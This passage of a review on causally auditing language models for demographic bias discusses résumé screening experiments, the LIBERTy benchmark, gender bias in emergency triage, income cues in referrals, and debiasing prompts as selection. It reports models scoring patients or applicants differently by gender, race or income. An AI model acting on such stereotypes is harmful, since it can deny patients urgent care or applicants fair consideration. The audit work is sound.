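- An Arabic male name instead of a European one: +0.001

Neither name effect was statistically significant, but the model weighed some attributes slightly differently for different groups. Otherwise ideal candidates scored 0.026 points lower if they had Arabic names. Candidates with Arabic names lost 0.071 points less than others for lack of experience, but 0.068 points more for having no track record. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that the model applies fundamentally different criteria to different groups. This seems too strong, since the penalty for inexperience is about 30 times as large as the 0.071-point difference.

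The design measures how strongly experience affects the score, but it cannot measure an indirect effect of gender because it removes the arrow from gender to experience. An auditor can estimate that effect by combining the measurement with data on real applicants. Suppose the share of candidates with too little experience were 10 percentage points higher among women than among men. The women's average score would then be about 0.1 × 2.25 = 0.23 points lower, more than 100 times the effect of the name. Whether that gap is acceptable depends on whether the job needs five years of experience.

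The small name effects also did not hold in every task. When Hoffmann and colleagues asked the model to rank three developers, it gave names and education more weight than it had when scoring developers individually. In a second occupation, writing web content for search engines, the model scored women significantly lower on average and Arabic men slightly higher than European men. Most of the platform's developers have male names, while the reverse is true in the second field, so the result might reflect a preference for the minority gender in one field only, but the data are not sufficient to tell.

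Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, controlled the qualifications more closely. They took 14 job descriptions from India and wrote a résumé for each that met every requirement. They then removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three preferred ones, in every combination, making 210 résumés in total. Experts agreed with the intended ranking in 79.6% of 186 comparisons. Four models with published weights (MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B) judged each résumé 20 times.

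The models differed widely in how they weighed the same qualification. Removing evidence of database skills from a software engineer's résumé lowered the score by 19.6 points out of 100 with GPT-OSS-120B, but by 3.9 with DeepSeek. The results also depended on the form of the question. Nemotron gave applicants missing three required qualifications lower scores in all 14 jobs, but shortlisted them less often in only two. An auditor who asked this model only for yes-or-no decisions could easily miss an effect of names, because the decisions barely changed even with large differences in merit.

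Direct comparisons between candidates had a different problem because the order of the résumés affected the choice. When the stronger of two résumés came first, DeepSeek and Nemotron chose it less than half the time. In a test that always put the man's résumé first, this preference for the second position could look like a preference for women.

Roy and colleagues then varied the names. Résumés with surnames associated with India's constitutionally protected castes and tribes did not score significantly differently from those with other surnames. A second test compared 400 first names associated with White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or South Asian men and women. It found 29 significant differences in Nemotron's scores and none in the other three models' scores. For the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé, Nemotron's median score was 78 with Hispanic male names and 85 with South Asian female names.

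Some pairs of names produced much larger gaps. DeepSeek gave one surgeon's résumé 30 points under the name Rahul Damor and 70 under Rahul Tiwari. However, Roy and colleagues picked these examples after seeing the results, and large gaps in both directions are likely to appear among so many combinations. The examples justify testing those names again with repeated queries, but they do not establish a bias against a caste.

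### A benchmark with a known causal graph

Factorial designs remove the links between attributes. PopResume preserves them, but the true effects are unknown. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) avoids both limitations by specifying the causal graph and its equations before generating any text. In its CV task, a model reads a personal statement and gives the applicant a label such as weak, qualified or outstanding. In the graph, gender affects the correct label only through mediators such as education and work experience.

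To create a pair of statements, the researchers first sample an applicant's attributes and record the random part of each equation. They choose a fictional personality and a template based on a real statement, and GPT-4o writes the first statement. For the second, they change one attribute, such as gender, and recalculate everything that depends on it, keeping the random parts the same. GPT-4o then writes a new statement with the same personality and template. If changing the gender alters the applicant's education, the new statement reflects that too.

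The 998 pairs show how the same applicant would have looked under the assumed graph if one attribute had been different. Because the equations are known, Toker and colleagues can also calculate how much the correct label should change. They measure a model's response by adding up the changes in the probabilities it assigns to the labels, ignoring their signs:

| | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
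| Effect on the correct label | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, trained on the task | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

GPT-4o responded less to all three attributes than the equations imply. Toker and colleagues attribute this to bias-reduction training. They may be right, but GPT-4o might instead give education and experience less weight than the equations do, because it did not learn this scoring rule from examples. The gender result doesn't show which explanation is right, because all of gender's correct effect runs through education and experience.

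GPT-4o's score of 0.21 for gender does not measure discrimination, because a model that ignored gender entirely would still react to the changed qualifications. An auditor could isolate an objectionable response by generating a third version in which gender changes but the mediators keep their original values. The score also has no direction, so it does not show whether a model favours men or women.

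The LIBERTy benchmark is most useful for testing methods of analysis. Toker and colleagues compared several ways of estimating how an attribute affects a model's answer. One uses a language model to rewrite the text as if the attribute were different, and another matches the original to a similar existing text with the other value of the attribute. On the CV task, the best of the matching methods put pairs of effects in the correct order 72% of the time, compared with 52% for rewriting. Yu and colleagues could check their method against known answers in a similar way. But LIBERTy's graph was invented, based loosely on US labour statistics, so even a perfect result would not show how gender affects real careers.

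### Which groups the models favour

Audits have found bias in opposite directions. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on race and 13 on gender, with more than 24,000 paired postings for each. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, accepted White candidates 2.12 percentage points more often than Black candidates, and men 1.92 points more often than women. Among models from 2024 onwards, the racial gap reversed, and every model either favoured women or showed no gender gap. Gao and colleagues regard both directions as unfair. They describe a change across generations, but GPT-3.5-turbo is the only 2023 model in their sample, so the older pattern may be specific to it.

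PopResume's results partly match those of Gao and colleagues. Mistral favoured non-White applicants by 2.8 to 4.3 points as accountants, teachers and nurses. For software developers, all four text models favoured women once the effect of qualifications was set aside, as Gao and colleagues' results would suggest. For accountants, though, Mistral favoured men by 2.5 points on the same comparison, while Gemini favoured women by 1.0.

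Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different effects. GPT-4o-mini's total effect for accountants favours men by 1.2 points, but men's qualifications account for more than this gap, and the remaining effect favours women by 0.4 points. An audit comparing average scores would report a bias against women, while one swapping names might report a small bias against men, and both could be correct.

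None of these audits covers the leading closed models released in autumn 2026. The newest evidence comes from the four open-weight models that Roy and colleagues tested, three of which showed no significant racial or ethnic differences. An employer therefore cannot infer the direction of bias from a model's age or developer, and has to test each model with the occupation, question format and applicants it will be used for.

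## Healthcare, where some social information is relevant

In hiring, an auditor can usually treat any effect of gender or race on a model's decision as a fault unless it operates through qualifications. Medicine has no such simple rule because some social information is medically relevant. Women clear the sleeping drug zolpidem from their blood more slowly than men, so in 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration halved the recommended dose for women. If a model recommended the old dose to everyone, its advice would not depend on sex, but it would leave many women drowsy the next morning. A patient's income, however, has no bearing on whether a head injury needs a scan.

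Li and colleagues call a decision's dependence on a social attribute *neutral* when the attribute is a proper reason for the decision, and *objectionable* when it should have made no difference. A model's answers show only that a decision changed with the attribute. Deciding whether neutral or objectionable dependence caused the change takes medical knowledge and sometimes moral judgment.

### Three pathways for one patient

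Suppose a 78-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with chest pain, and a model has to recommend either an overnight stay or further tests as an outpatient. The social attribute A is her age, and it can reach the decision Y in three ways:

- **Biology:** age → risk of heart disease → decision.
- **Access to care:** age → she no longer drives → she can't easily come back tomorrow for a test → decision.
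- **Stereotype:** age → an assumption that older people complain of vague aches or gain little from treatment → decision.

Clinicians would keep the first pathway and reject the third. Most would also keep the second if they had asked the patient how she would get home. Her age makes her less likely to drive, but many people her age do. As with business necessity in hiring, someone has to judge which mediators are good reasons for a decision.

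The biological pathway can also look like a direct effect. If the notes don't record the patient's risk of heart disease, the model has to estimate it partly from the patient's age. An auditor who changes only the age in the notes will then measure the combined effect of this estimate and any stereotype about age. A direct effect in medicine can therefore include both legitimate medical inference and bias.

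### Three targets for a fair decision

An auditor could ask a medical model to meet any of these conditions:

- **Full independence:** P(Y | A) = P(Y). Every group receives each decision at the same rate. This is how Li and colleagues define an unbiased decision.
- **Independence given clinical need:** P(Y | A, W) = P(Y | W), where W is the patient's need. Equally ill patients receive each decision at the same rate, whatever their group.
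- **Removal of chosen pathways:** changing A no longer changes Y through the pathways that the auditor has marked as objectionable. The other pathways stay.

Full independence can harm a group that has more disease. Suppose a hospital has 300 scans for two groups of 1,000 patients, and the doctors can tell from the symptoms who needs one.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who have the disease | 200 | 100 |
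| Scans allocated by need | 200 | 100 |
| Scans under full independence | 150 | 150 |
| Missed cases under full independence | 50 | 0 |
| Unnecessary scans under full independence | 0 | 50 |

Equal scanning rates leave 50 people in the first group undiagnosed. With 400 scans, the hospital could scan 200 people in each group and miss nobody, but it would scan 100 healthy people to make the rates match.

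Independence given need avoids this problem if the hospital measures need correctly. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used algorithm that used patients' past healthcare costs to estimate how ill they were. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on other patients who were just as ill, so the algorithm rated Black patients as lower-risk. It could discriminate even if it treated patients with equal recorded costs identically, regardless of race. A gap in overall rates is therefore worth investigating even where full independence would be the wrong target.

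The second and third targets conflict over access to care. Suppose two patients have the same heart risk, but only one can return the next day. The second target, independence given need, requires the same decision for both. The third, removing chosen pathways, lets the hospital keep only the patient who cannot return overnight for observation. The third target therefore suits medicine best, but it is the hardest to test because the auditor must first separate the pathways.

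### Race in kidney formulas

Doctors have argued for years about one such pathway, the use of race in estimating kidney function. Healthy kidneys remove creatinine, a waste product of muscle, from the blood, so laboratories estimate kidney function from a patient's creatinine level, age and sex. Until recently, most US laboratories used formulas that also included race. One of them, the 2009 CKD-EPI equation, multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black, so the same creatinine level indicated healthier kidneys in a Black patient than in a non-Black patient of the same age and sex.

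The developers included the term because Black participants in their data had higher creatinine than other participants with the same measured kidney function. Many doctors attributed this to a difference in average muscle mass, which would make the pathway biological. Critics replied that the evidence for this was weak and that race is a crude proxy for an individual's muscle mass.

The race term also affected treatment. US patients can generally begin to accumulate waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimated kidney function falls to 20. If the formula gave 18 before the race term was applied, a Black patient's estimate became 18 × 1.159 = 20.9, and the patient had to wait for their kidneys to get worse before they could begin accumulating time.

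In 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation that left out race but kept sex. In the developers' validation data, the old equation had overestimated kidney function by a median of 3.7 units in Black participants and 0.5 in others. The new one underestimates it by 3.6 units in Black participants and overestimates it by 3.9 in others. Removing race therefore redistributed the errors without reducing them overall. The task force also recommended wider use of cystatin C, a blood protein that depends less on muscle than creatinine does. Estimates that use both substances are more accurate and differ less between the groups, so better measurement removed much of the reason for using race.

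Language models have learned from decades of text that includes older medical ideas. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) describes an earlier test in which researchers asked four commercial models nine questions about race-based medical misconceptions. Every model repeated some debunked claims.

### Gender in emergency triage

US emergency departments commonly sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from 1 (needs immediate life-saving treatment) to 5 (least urgent). In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) took 9,346 cases from a Boston hospital's records and presented each patient once as a woman and once as a man, changing the first name to match but keeping the complaint, vital signs, history and medication the same. They left out cases where the swap makes no medical sense, such as pregnancy and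 prostate complaints.

The five models Young and Matthews tested gave the two versions different ESI levels in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs. These figures exaggerate the effect of gender. In another condition, they removed the name, age and gender and changed the pronouns to "they", which should have made the two versions identical. DeepSeek-V3.1 still gave different levels in 11.9% of pairs, compared with 12.0% when the gender was visible. Nemotron-3-Super gave different levels in 63.5%, more than when the gender was visible. Most of these two models' disagreements therefore look like random variation. Young and Matthews measured that variation directly only for Gemini-3-Flash, where it was 0.4%.

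The direction of the disagreements is more informative, because random variation should affect both sexes equally. DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in about 8.2% of pairs and the man as less urgent in about 3.8%, a ratio of 2.15 and a net difference of 4.4 percentage points. The ratio fell to 1.00 when the demographic details were removed. Gemini's ratio was 1.34, and the other three models' ratios were between 0.92 and 1.11. DeepSeek's bias was strongest for chest pain, where it rated the woman as less urgent in 91 pairs and the man as less urgent in 10.

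Since the clinical text never changed, the test measures a direct effect of the stated gender and name. Part of that effect could reflect biology: men are more likely than women of the same age to have coronary heart disease, so a model might rate a man's chest pain as more urgent. But that difference in risk narrows with age, while Gemini's ratio across all complaints rose from 0.91 for patients under 45 to 2.13 for those over 64. This fits a stereotype about older women better than biology. Ratios by age for chest pain alone would be a stronger test.

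Comparing patient outcomes would not have revealed the problem, because among patients to whom DeepSeek gave the same ESI level, hospital admission rates for women and men differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. A model can be calibrated in this sense and still rate a patient as less urgent because the notes say she is a woman.

Young and Matthews also tested which cue mattered. For DeepSeek, the ratio was 1.57 when they changed only the gender words and kept the name, and 1.02 when they swapped the name for another of the same gender and race. So DeepSeek was responding mainly to the stated gender. The ratio was 1.25 when they removed name and gender but kept age. They conclude that age carries some of DeepSeek's bias, but this doesn't follow, because they compared each edited case with its original, in which the gender was still visible. The 1.25 may be part of the gender effect.

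### Income, insurance and labels in the notes

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, published one of the largest audits of medical models in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, the models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often recommended no further testing for low-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients. It reports that they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times more often for LGBTQIA+ groups.

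The clinical details were identical, so the study measures responses to labels. It does not show whether a label affected those responses through an assumption about ability to pay, a belief about disease rates or a stereotype. Some of these inferences could be medically relevant. For example, a homeless patient may have nowhere to keep a wound clean, but a doctor would want to ask about this before choosing a more invasive treatment.

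*Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) studied one of these pathways more closely. Every patient described the same two weeks of headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, which can be signs of dangerous pressure in the skull. Some patients added a sentence about their insurance, work or housing, and others gave only a ZIP code. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent 23% of patients from "one of the nicer postcodes" to the emergency room and 73% of those in public housing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent 63% of patients with private insurance and all uninsured patients.

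When given only a ZIP code, Gemini sent 75.1% of patients from poor areas to the emergency room and 63.7% of those from rich areas, and the poor area had the higher rate in all six pairs. Claude's gap was 0.1 points, with a p-value of 0.31. Wong concludes that Claude responds to income when the patient states it but not when it has to be inferred. The figures support only part of this. In samples of this size, so small a gap can have that p-value only if nearly all the answers were the same, so Claude must have sent almost everyone to the emergency room and could not have sent poor patients noticeably more often. The result does show that a wealthy ZIP code did not lower Claude's referral rate, whereas stated private insurance did.

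Wong suggests that the models assume poorer patients can't get a follow-up appointment. In the US this can be a sound reason for a referral, because emergency departments have to treat people regardless of ability to pay. Gemini's severity ratings hardly changed with the patient's circumstances, which also suggests that those circumstances affected its choice of destination but not its assessment of the danger. A similar assumption, that poorer patients can't pay, could explain why they received fewer scans in the Mount Sinai study.

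Wong still objects to the inference for three reasons. A ZIP code describes an area, and an individual patient there may have an excellent doctor. None of 2,100 Gemini answers to patients who gave a ZIP code mentioned income, cost or location, so a patient could not correct a wrong assumption. These symptoms also need urgent attention in anyone, so Gemini put wealthy patients at risk when it did not refer them. This last objection is the strongest because it applies even if the assumption about access is right.

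The experiment can't show whether the gap comes from assumptions about the patient's access to care or from stereotypes, since the sentence about income may suggest both. An auditor could add a line to every case saying that the patient has a regular doctor and an appointment tomorrow. If the gap disappeared, assumptions about access were probably the cause.

Explanations can also suggest bias that did not change the decision. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) warns that a model may add assumptions about a patient's lifestyle or pain perception to its explanation even when its final answer stays the same. An audit that checks only the decision Y would miss these assumptions, but a clinician who later reads the notes might notice them.

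Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center used real outcomes to judge whether adding a detail to a patient's record led models to make harmful choices. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes how they paired emergency patients who looked equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later got worse, and had the models choose whom to see first. They then added one detail to the record of the patient who got worse. Calling this patient a frequent visitor made the models switch to the wrong patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and adding a psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance caused no consistent harm.

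Jarrett and colleagues also came closest to isolating the effect of stereotypes. They described the same fact about a patient in neutral or stigmatising words, for instance calling the person either an established patient with several chronic conditions or a heavy user of the emergency department. The stigmatising version caused more harmful changes in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. If the two descriptions contain the same medical information, this extra harm can't come from biology or access. But they may differ slightly, since "heavy user" also indicates how often the patient comes.

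### Pain treatment

US doctors have long given less pain relief to Black and Hispanic patients than to White ones. In one emergency-department study that Young and Matthews cite in their pain audit, 45% of women received an opioid, compared with 56% of men with similar pain scores. The early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 also varied their treatment of pain by race and gender. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* found that the Chinese model Qwen suggested that women needed less pain medication.

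Young and Matthews looked for such differences in 17 newer models, some of which they ran with several settings. They used six cases of acute pain they had drafted with a language model and 50 a clinician had written for an earlier study. Each patient was a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman. The text either stated the patient's race and sex or gave a name instead, and the clinician-written cases also kept the pronouns. In the larger of their two studies, none of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The pain ratings were equivalent to within one point on a 0-to-10 scale.

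The evidence on opioids is weaker. In the smaller study, Young and Matthews could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often the models recommended a strong opioid. With 50 cases, an effect as large as DeepSeek's 4.4 points in triage could easily go unnoticed. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. Depending on the model and settings, the White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers.

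Like the triage test, this one measures only direct effects, so it can't show whether a model responds properly when pain or illness itself differs between groups.

### Prompts tested on clinical decisions

Wong's study and Young and Matthews's EQUITRIAGE audit both tested instructions to disregard social attributes. Wong told the models to assess urgency independently of occupation, insurance and home address, and to consider the worst plausible cause of the symptoms. Young and Matthews told theirs to use only clinical severity and not let demographics influence the judgment.

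| Study and model | Measure | No instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gap between poor and rich ZIP codes | 11.4 points | 5.8 points |
| Wong, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Spread across stated circumstances | 50 points | 17 points |
| Wong, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Spread across stated circumstances | 37 points | 0 points |
| Wong, GPT-5.4-mini | Spread across stated circumstances | 13 points | 7 points |
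| Young and Matthews, Gemini-3-Flash | Disagreements against women per one against men | 1.34 | 1.10 |
| Young and Matthews, DeepSeek-V3.1 | Disagreements against women per one against men | 2.15 | 2.12 |

Wong's instruction helped all three models, although it widened Gemini's gap in one of the six pairs of areas. But it combined two changes, and one of them, telling the model to consider the worst plausible cause, should lead it to send more patients to the emergency room, whoever they are. Once nearly everyone is sent, the gap has to shrink. Sending nearly everyone is a good outcome for these symptoms, but it doesn't show that the model stopped responding to income. With a milder complaint, the same instruction might send many people to hospital unnecessarily.

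In the triage test, the fairness instruction barely changed DeepSeek's bias and made two other models less consistent. GPT-4.1-Nano gave the two versions of a case different triage levels in 38.1% of pairs, up from 9.9%, and Mistral-Small-3.2 did so in 34.3%, up from 12.7%. Young and Matthews suggest that the instruction drew attention to gender. It may instead have made the answers less stable in general, but they did not test this by repeating identical cases with these models.

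Asking for step-by-step reasoning did more damage. All five models agreed less with the hospital's triage levels, and Gemini-3-Flash put 93% of patients in the most urgent category. Its disagreements were then evenly split between women and men. A model that assigns every patient the same level satisfies full independence but is useless for triage.

Aljohani and colleagues tested ten open-weight models on children's emergency cases, using a prompt that told the models to ignore race, language, insurance and housing, among other things. They added one line of background to each case. This changed the ESI level in 16.0% of comparisons for the basic Qwen2.5-7B model, and in 5.3% after they trained it further on triage cases. They didn't test the models without the instruction, so its effect is unknown. The totals also include comparisons where the added line gave a detail such as arrival by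 ambulance, which a nurse might reasonably consider. Because the original cases had no extra line, some changes may be due to the presence of added text rather than its content.

Examples in the prompt may work better than instructions. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model-Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting* (2025) reports that adding representative past cases made predictions of death in intensive care more accurate and fairer across groups.

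### Difference awareness

An instruction to ignore sex could also stop a model from using it where it should, as with zolpidem. Swap tests can't detect this error, because they count every difference between the two versions as a fault. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as unfair.

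Wang and colleagues wrote eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each to test whether models can tell when it is appropriate to treat groups differently. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half the questions and treats them alike in the other half. In one question, a clothing store forbids headwear, and the model must say what the store may stop a job applicant from wearing. The store may refuse a baseball cap but not a hijab, because US law requires employers to make reasonable allowance for religion. Four benchmarks test facts or law, and the other four test value judgments. Wang and colleagues state these judgments openly so that users can reject them.

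They calculate two scores. Difference awareness is the share of correct answers among the questions where the model should distinguish between the groups. A model that picks the right group in 600 of 1,000 such questions scores 0.6, random guessing scores about 0.33, and a model that always answers "no difference" scores 0. Contextual awareness measures whether the model distinguishes between groups only when it should, since a model could otherwise do well by always distinguishing between them.

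Wang and colleagues tested ten models and found that existing methods of reducing bias can backfire. A prompt that warns a model against prejudice may lead it to deny a factual difference.

None of the eight benchmarks is medical. A clinical version could ask about the zolpidem dose, which should depend on sex, and the severity of a broken leg, which should not. An auditor would ask both questions with and without the debiasing prompt. Wong and the EQUITRIAGE audit included only decisions they expected to stay the same across social groups, so their results can't show whether the instructions also suppressed medically useful information.

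## How selection creates and removes associations

The same instruction to ignore demographics reduced Gemini's bias in the triage test but left DeepSeek's almost unchanged. Li and colleagues theorize that a selection process put the stereotypes into the training text, and that a debiasing prompt such as this one acts as a second selection that counteracts the first.

### Berkson's paradox

In 1946, Joseph Berkson pointed out that two unrelated conditions can appear linked among hospital patients, using diabetes and gallbladder inflammation as his example. Suppose that 10% of a town's 10,000 people have diabetes, 10% have an inflamed gallbladder, and neither condition affects the other. The hospital admits everyone who has either condition, plus 10% of everyone else for reasons such as broken legs.

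| | In the town | Of these, inflamed gallbladder | In the hospital | Of these, inflamed gallbladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With diabetes | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 1,000 | 100 (10%) |
| Without diabetes | 9,000 | 900 (10%) | 1,710 | 900 (53%) |

Patients without diabetes must have been in hospital for some other reason, and for about half of them that reason was gallbladder disease. A researcher who looked only at the hospital's patients might therefore wrongly conclude that diabetes protects the gallbladder. Admission is a collider, because both diseases can lead to it, and studying only patients conditions on it.

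*Healthcare utilization is a collider* describes a hypothetical class of medical students looking for a link between gout and rheumatoid arthritis, which are unrelated in the example. Half the class uses 10,000 randomly chosen patient charts and finds no link. The other half analyses its data in the same way but uses only patients from the rheumatology clinic, and concludes that gout might protect against arthritis. More careful statistics on the same clinic patients would not reveal the mistake.

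Selection can also hide a real effect. Suppose 80 of 100 infected people have a cough, compared with 20 of 100 uninfected people. If a study includes 20 people from each of the four combinations of infection and cough, half of the infected participants and half of the uninfected participants will have a cough. The study will then show no association between the infection and coughing, even though the infection causes coughing. Selection can also strengthen an association or reverse its direction, depending on whom a study includes. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* warns of this in studies of hospitalised patients.

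An association from selection is a poor guide to what happens when someone changes one of the variables. Chen, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection*, use the example of a mechanic who sees only cars that failed to start. Suppose that 10% of all cars have a dead battery and, independently, 10% have a broken starter. In the garage, every car with a good battery has a broken starter. But putting a good battery into a car doesn't break its starter, and nine out of ten cars with dead batteries will start with a new one.

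### A corpus of a thousand texts

Li and colleagues apply the same idea to the text that language models learn from. They imagine an ideally diverse body of text, written without discrimination or stereotypes, in which gender and occupation are unrelated. They treat the real training corpus as a selection from this text, with too many male executives and female secretaries.

Suppose the imagined corpus has 1,000 texts, with 250 for each combination of gender (man or woman) and job (executive or secretary). Selection S keeps each stereotyped text with probability 0.9 and each other text with probability 0.1. A second selection then reverses these probabilities.

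| | Imagined corpus | After selection S | After the reversed selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, executive | 250 | 225 | 22.5 |
| Woman, executive | 250 | 25 | 22.5 |
| Man, secretary | 250 | 25 | 22.5 |
| Woman, secretary | 250 | 225 | 22.5 |
| Men among executives | 50% | 90% | 50% |

The counts are averages, so they needn't be whole numbers. After the first selection, a model that learned from this corpus would predict that nine in ten executives are men. The reversed selection removes the association completely.

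A correction at half strength uses the square roots of the reversed probabilities. It keeps about 32% of the stereotyped texts and 95% of the others, which leaves about 71 male executives and 24 female ones, so 75% are still men. This is under-correction. In general, the training corpus has 9 male executives for every female one, and a correction of strength k divides this ratio by 9 to the power k:

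men per woman among executives = 9 / 9ᵏ

| Strength k | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men among executives | 90% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 10% |

Any strength above 1 over-corrects, so the model would predict that most executives are women. A correction can also overshoot because the original bias was milder. If 75% of the accountants in the corpus are men, there are 3 men for every woman. The correction that balances the executives divides that ratio by 9, leaving one man for every three women. A single debiasing prompt could therefore under-correct for one occupation and over-correct for another, and a user who can't see the training data can't calculate the right strength in advance.

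Li and colleagues tested corrections of different strengths on GPT-3.5, using sentences like the one about the driver and the teacher. In a longer debiasing prompt, they told the model what share of the people in each of two occupations, such as physicians and secretaries, are women. When the prompt gave 50% for both, the model answered correctly 83.0% of the time if the pronoun fitted the stereotype and 68.4% if it went against it. Equal shares give no reason to link a pronoun with one occupation over the other, so the remaining gap of 14.7 points suggests under-correction.

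When the prompt gave a figure of 100%, the gap narrowed to 7.6 points but did not reverse. In the paper's example, the prompt describes both the physician and the secretary as always female, which is no reason to connect "she" with the physician, so this result isn't good evidence that prompts rarely over-correct.

### Selection in real training text

Emily McMilin, an independent researcher, found patterns in real models that selection could explain. *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (McMilin, 2022) asks readers to guess the gender of a random person born in 1801. Their guess would be no better than chance. If the person has a Wikipedia page, however, "man" is a much better guess, because few women of that time had access to the education and positions that led to lasting recognition. Selecting people with Wikipedia pages therefore creates an association between birth date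 and gender that is absent in the whole population. A model that learns mainly from such pages cannot compare them with the wider population.

McMilin tested this with sentences such as "In 1953, ___ was a teenager", where the model fills in a pronoun and nothing in the sentence indicates gender. The dates ran from 1801 to 2001, and other sentences named a country instead of a date. The models' pronoun choices correlated with both the date and the country. In a later version of *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks*, McMilin (2022) extended the test to models as recent as GPT-4 Turbo Preview and found that model size made relatively little difference.

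The same paper includes a simulation in which selection keeps only about 5% of the data. This selection strongly distorted predictions when the input contained no real evidence about the answer, but hardly at all when it did. If language models behave similarly, stereotypes will affect their decisions most when a case contains little other evidence.

McMilin also argues that nobody can recover the original relationship from the selected text alone. The reversed selection worked in the executive example only because we knew the probabilities that produced the corpus.

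These correlations fit the selection theory, but other causes could also produce them. Many employers used to refuse to hire women as executives, so gender affected occupation, and even a complete record of the period would contain mostly male executives. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by imagining a corpus free of historical discrimination, so their S covers both discrimination in society and the choice of which texts to include. This is consistent, but it makes the 50% in the example a moral target rather than a description of any real group of executives.

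Zeyu Tang and Kun Zhang, who co-wrote the paper, have also worked on distinguishing selection from other causes. In *Detecting and Identifying Selection Structure in Sequential Data*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2024) warn that confusing selection with direct causes or hidden common causes can distort our understanding of how data arose. The distinction matters if a model has to answer questions about history, because it would be wrong to behave as if half of all executives in 1960 had been women. It may not matter to someone who only wants the model to ignore gender when it screens applicants, since the model learns the association either way.

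### Two graphs, one for the text and one for the model

Li and colleagues draw one graph of how the training text came about and another of how a model answers a prompt. The first graph has the following variables, illustrated by the sentence in which a driver offers a ride to a teacher "but she had an accident on the way".

| Variable | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Social category | The social attribute A | Gender |
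| Entity | The people involved | A driver and a teacher |
| Scenario | The situation that calls for a decision | A car ride with an accident |
| Social-agnostic fact | Content stated without the attribute | The sentence with "the driver" or "the teacher" in place of "she" |
| Social-salient text | Text in which the attribute is explicit | The original sentence with "she" |
| Text derived from the fact | A conclusion based on the evidence | The driver probably had the accident |
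| Selection S | The process that favours some combinations | Too many texts about female teachers |

S connects gender with the entities and scenarios. Li and colleagues assume that gender and occupation have no direct causal link and no common cause, so without S they would be unrelated.

The second graph describes the model. It contains a representation of each of the first five variables, meaning whatever inside the model corresponds to gender, to the driver, and so on. The model's potential decision Y replaces the text derived from the fact, and S remains because the model has learned the associations that S created. Li and colleagues then number six arrows along which social information can reach the decision:

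| Arrows | Where they lead | What they carry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | From social category to social-salient text | The explicit attribute, here the pronoun "she" |
| 2 and 3 | From entity and from scenario to social-agnostic fact | Associations created by S, for example between teachers and women |
| 4 and 5 | From social-agnostic fact to social-salient text and to the decision | Whatever arrows 2 and 3 brought in |
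| 6 | From social-salient text to the decision | The explicit attribute, and anything that came through the fact |

The most obvious route is arrow 1 followed by arrow 6, in which the model reads "she" and uses it to choose the teacher. The other route doesn't need a pronoun. Gender and occupation both influence S, and training on the selected text conditions on S, which links them just as hospital admission linked diabetes and gallbladder disease. The word "teacher" in the social-agnostic fact is therefore associated with women, and this association affects the decision, so deleting every pronoun from a text may not remove the influence of gender.

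The diagram has no arrow directly from the social category to the decision, because the model receives all social information through text. This fits the earlier finding that a "direct" effect in a language model is an effect of cues that the analyst didn't record in enough detail.

The graph is less suitable for hiring. It has no arrow from gender to qualifications, although gender affects education and experience among real applicants. It also puts everything that doesn't mention the attribute into a single variable, the social-agnostic fact, which would include both years of experience and an applicant's address. An employer who wants to keep the effect of job-relevant mediators (B) and block that of proxies (R) needs to separate them. Li and colleagues say that users can add variables to suit a particular setting, so someone could adapt the graph for hiring.

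### Why the prompt appears as a selection

Li and colleagues represent the effect of a prompt by adding another selection variable, "prompt properly considered" (PPC), which equals 1 when the model takes the prompt fully into account. They do not treat the prompt as an intervention, because the model's representations existed before it and the user can't set them. The prompt affects PPC, and PPC is connected with the representations of all five variables. When PPC = 1, the model favours combinations of these representations that agree with the prompt. If the prompt asks the model to assume that men and women are equally common among drivers and teachers, PPC works like the reversed selection in the executive example. Li and colleagues use this graph to derive three prompting strategies that try to remove different associations.

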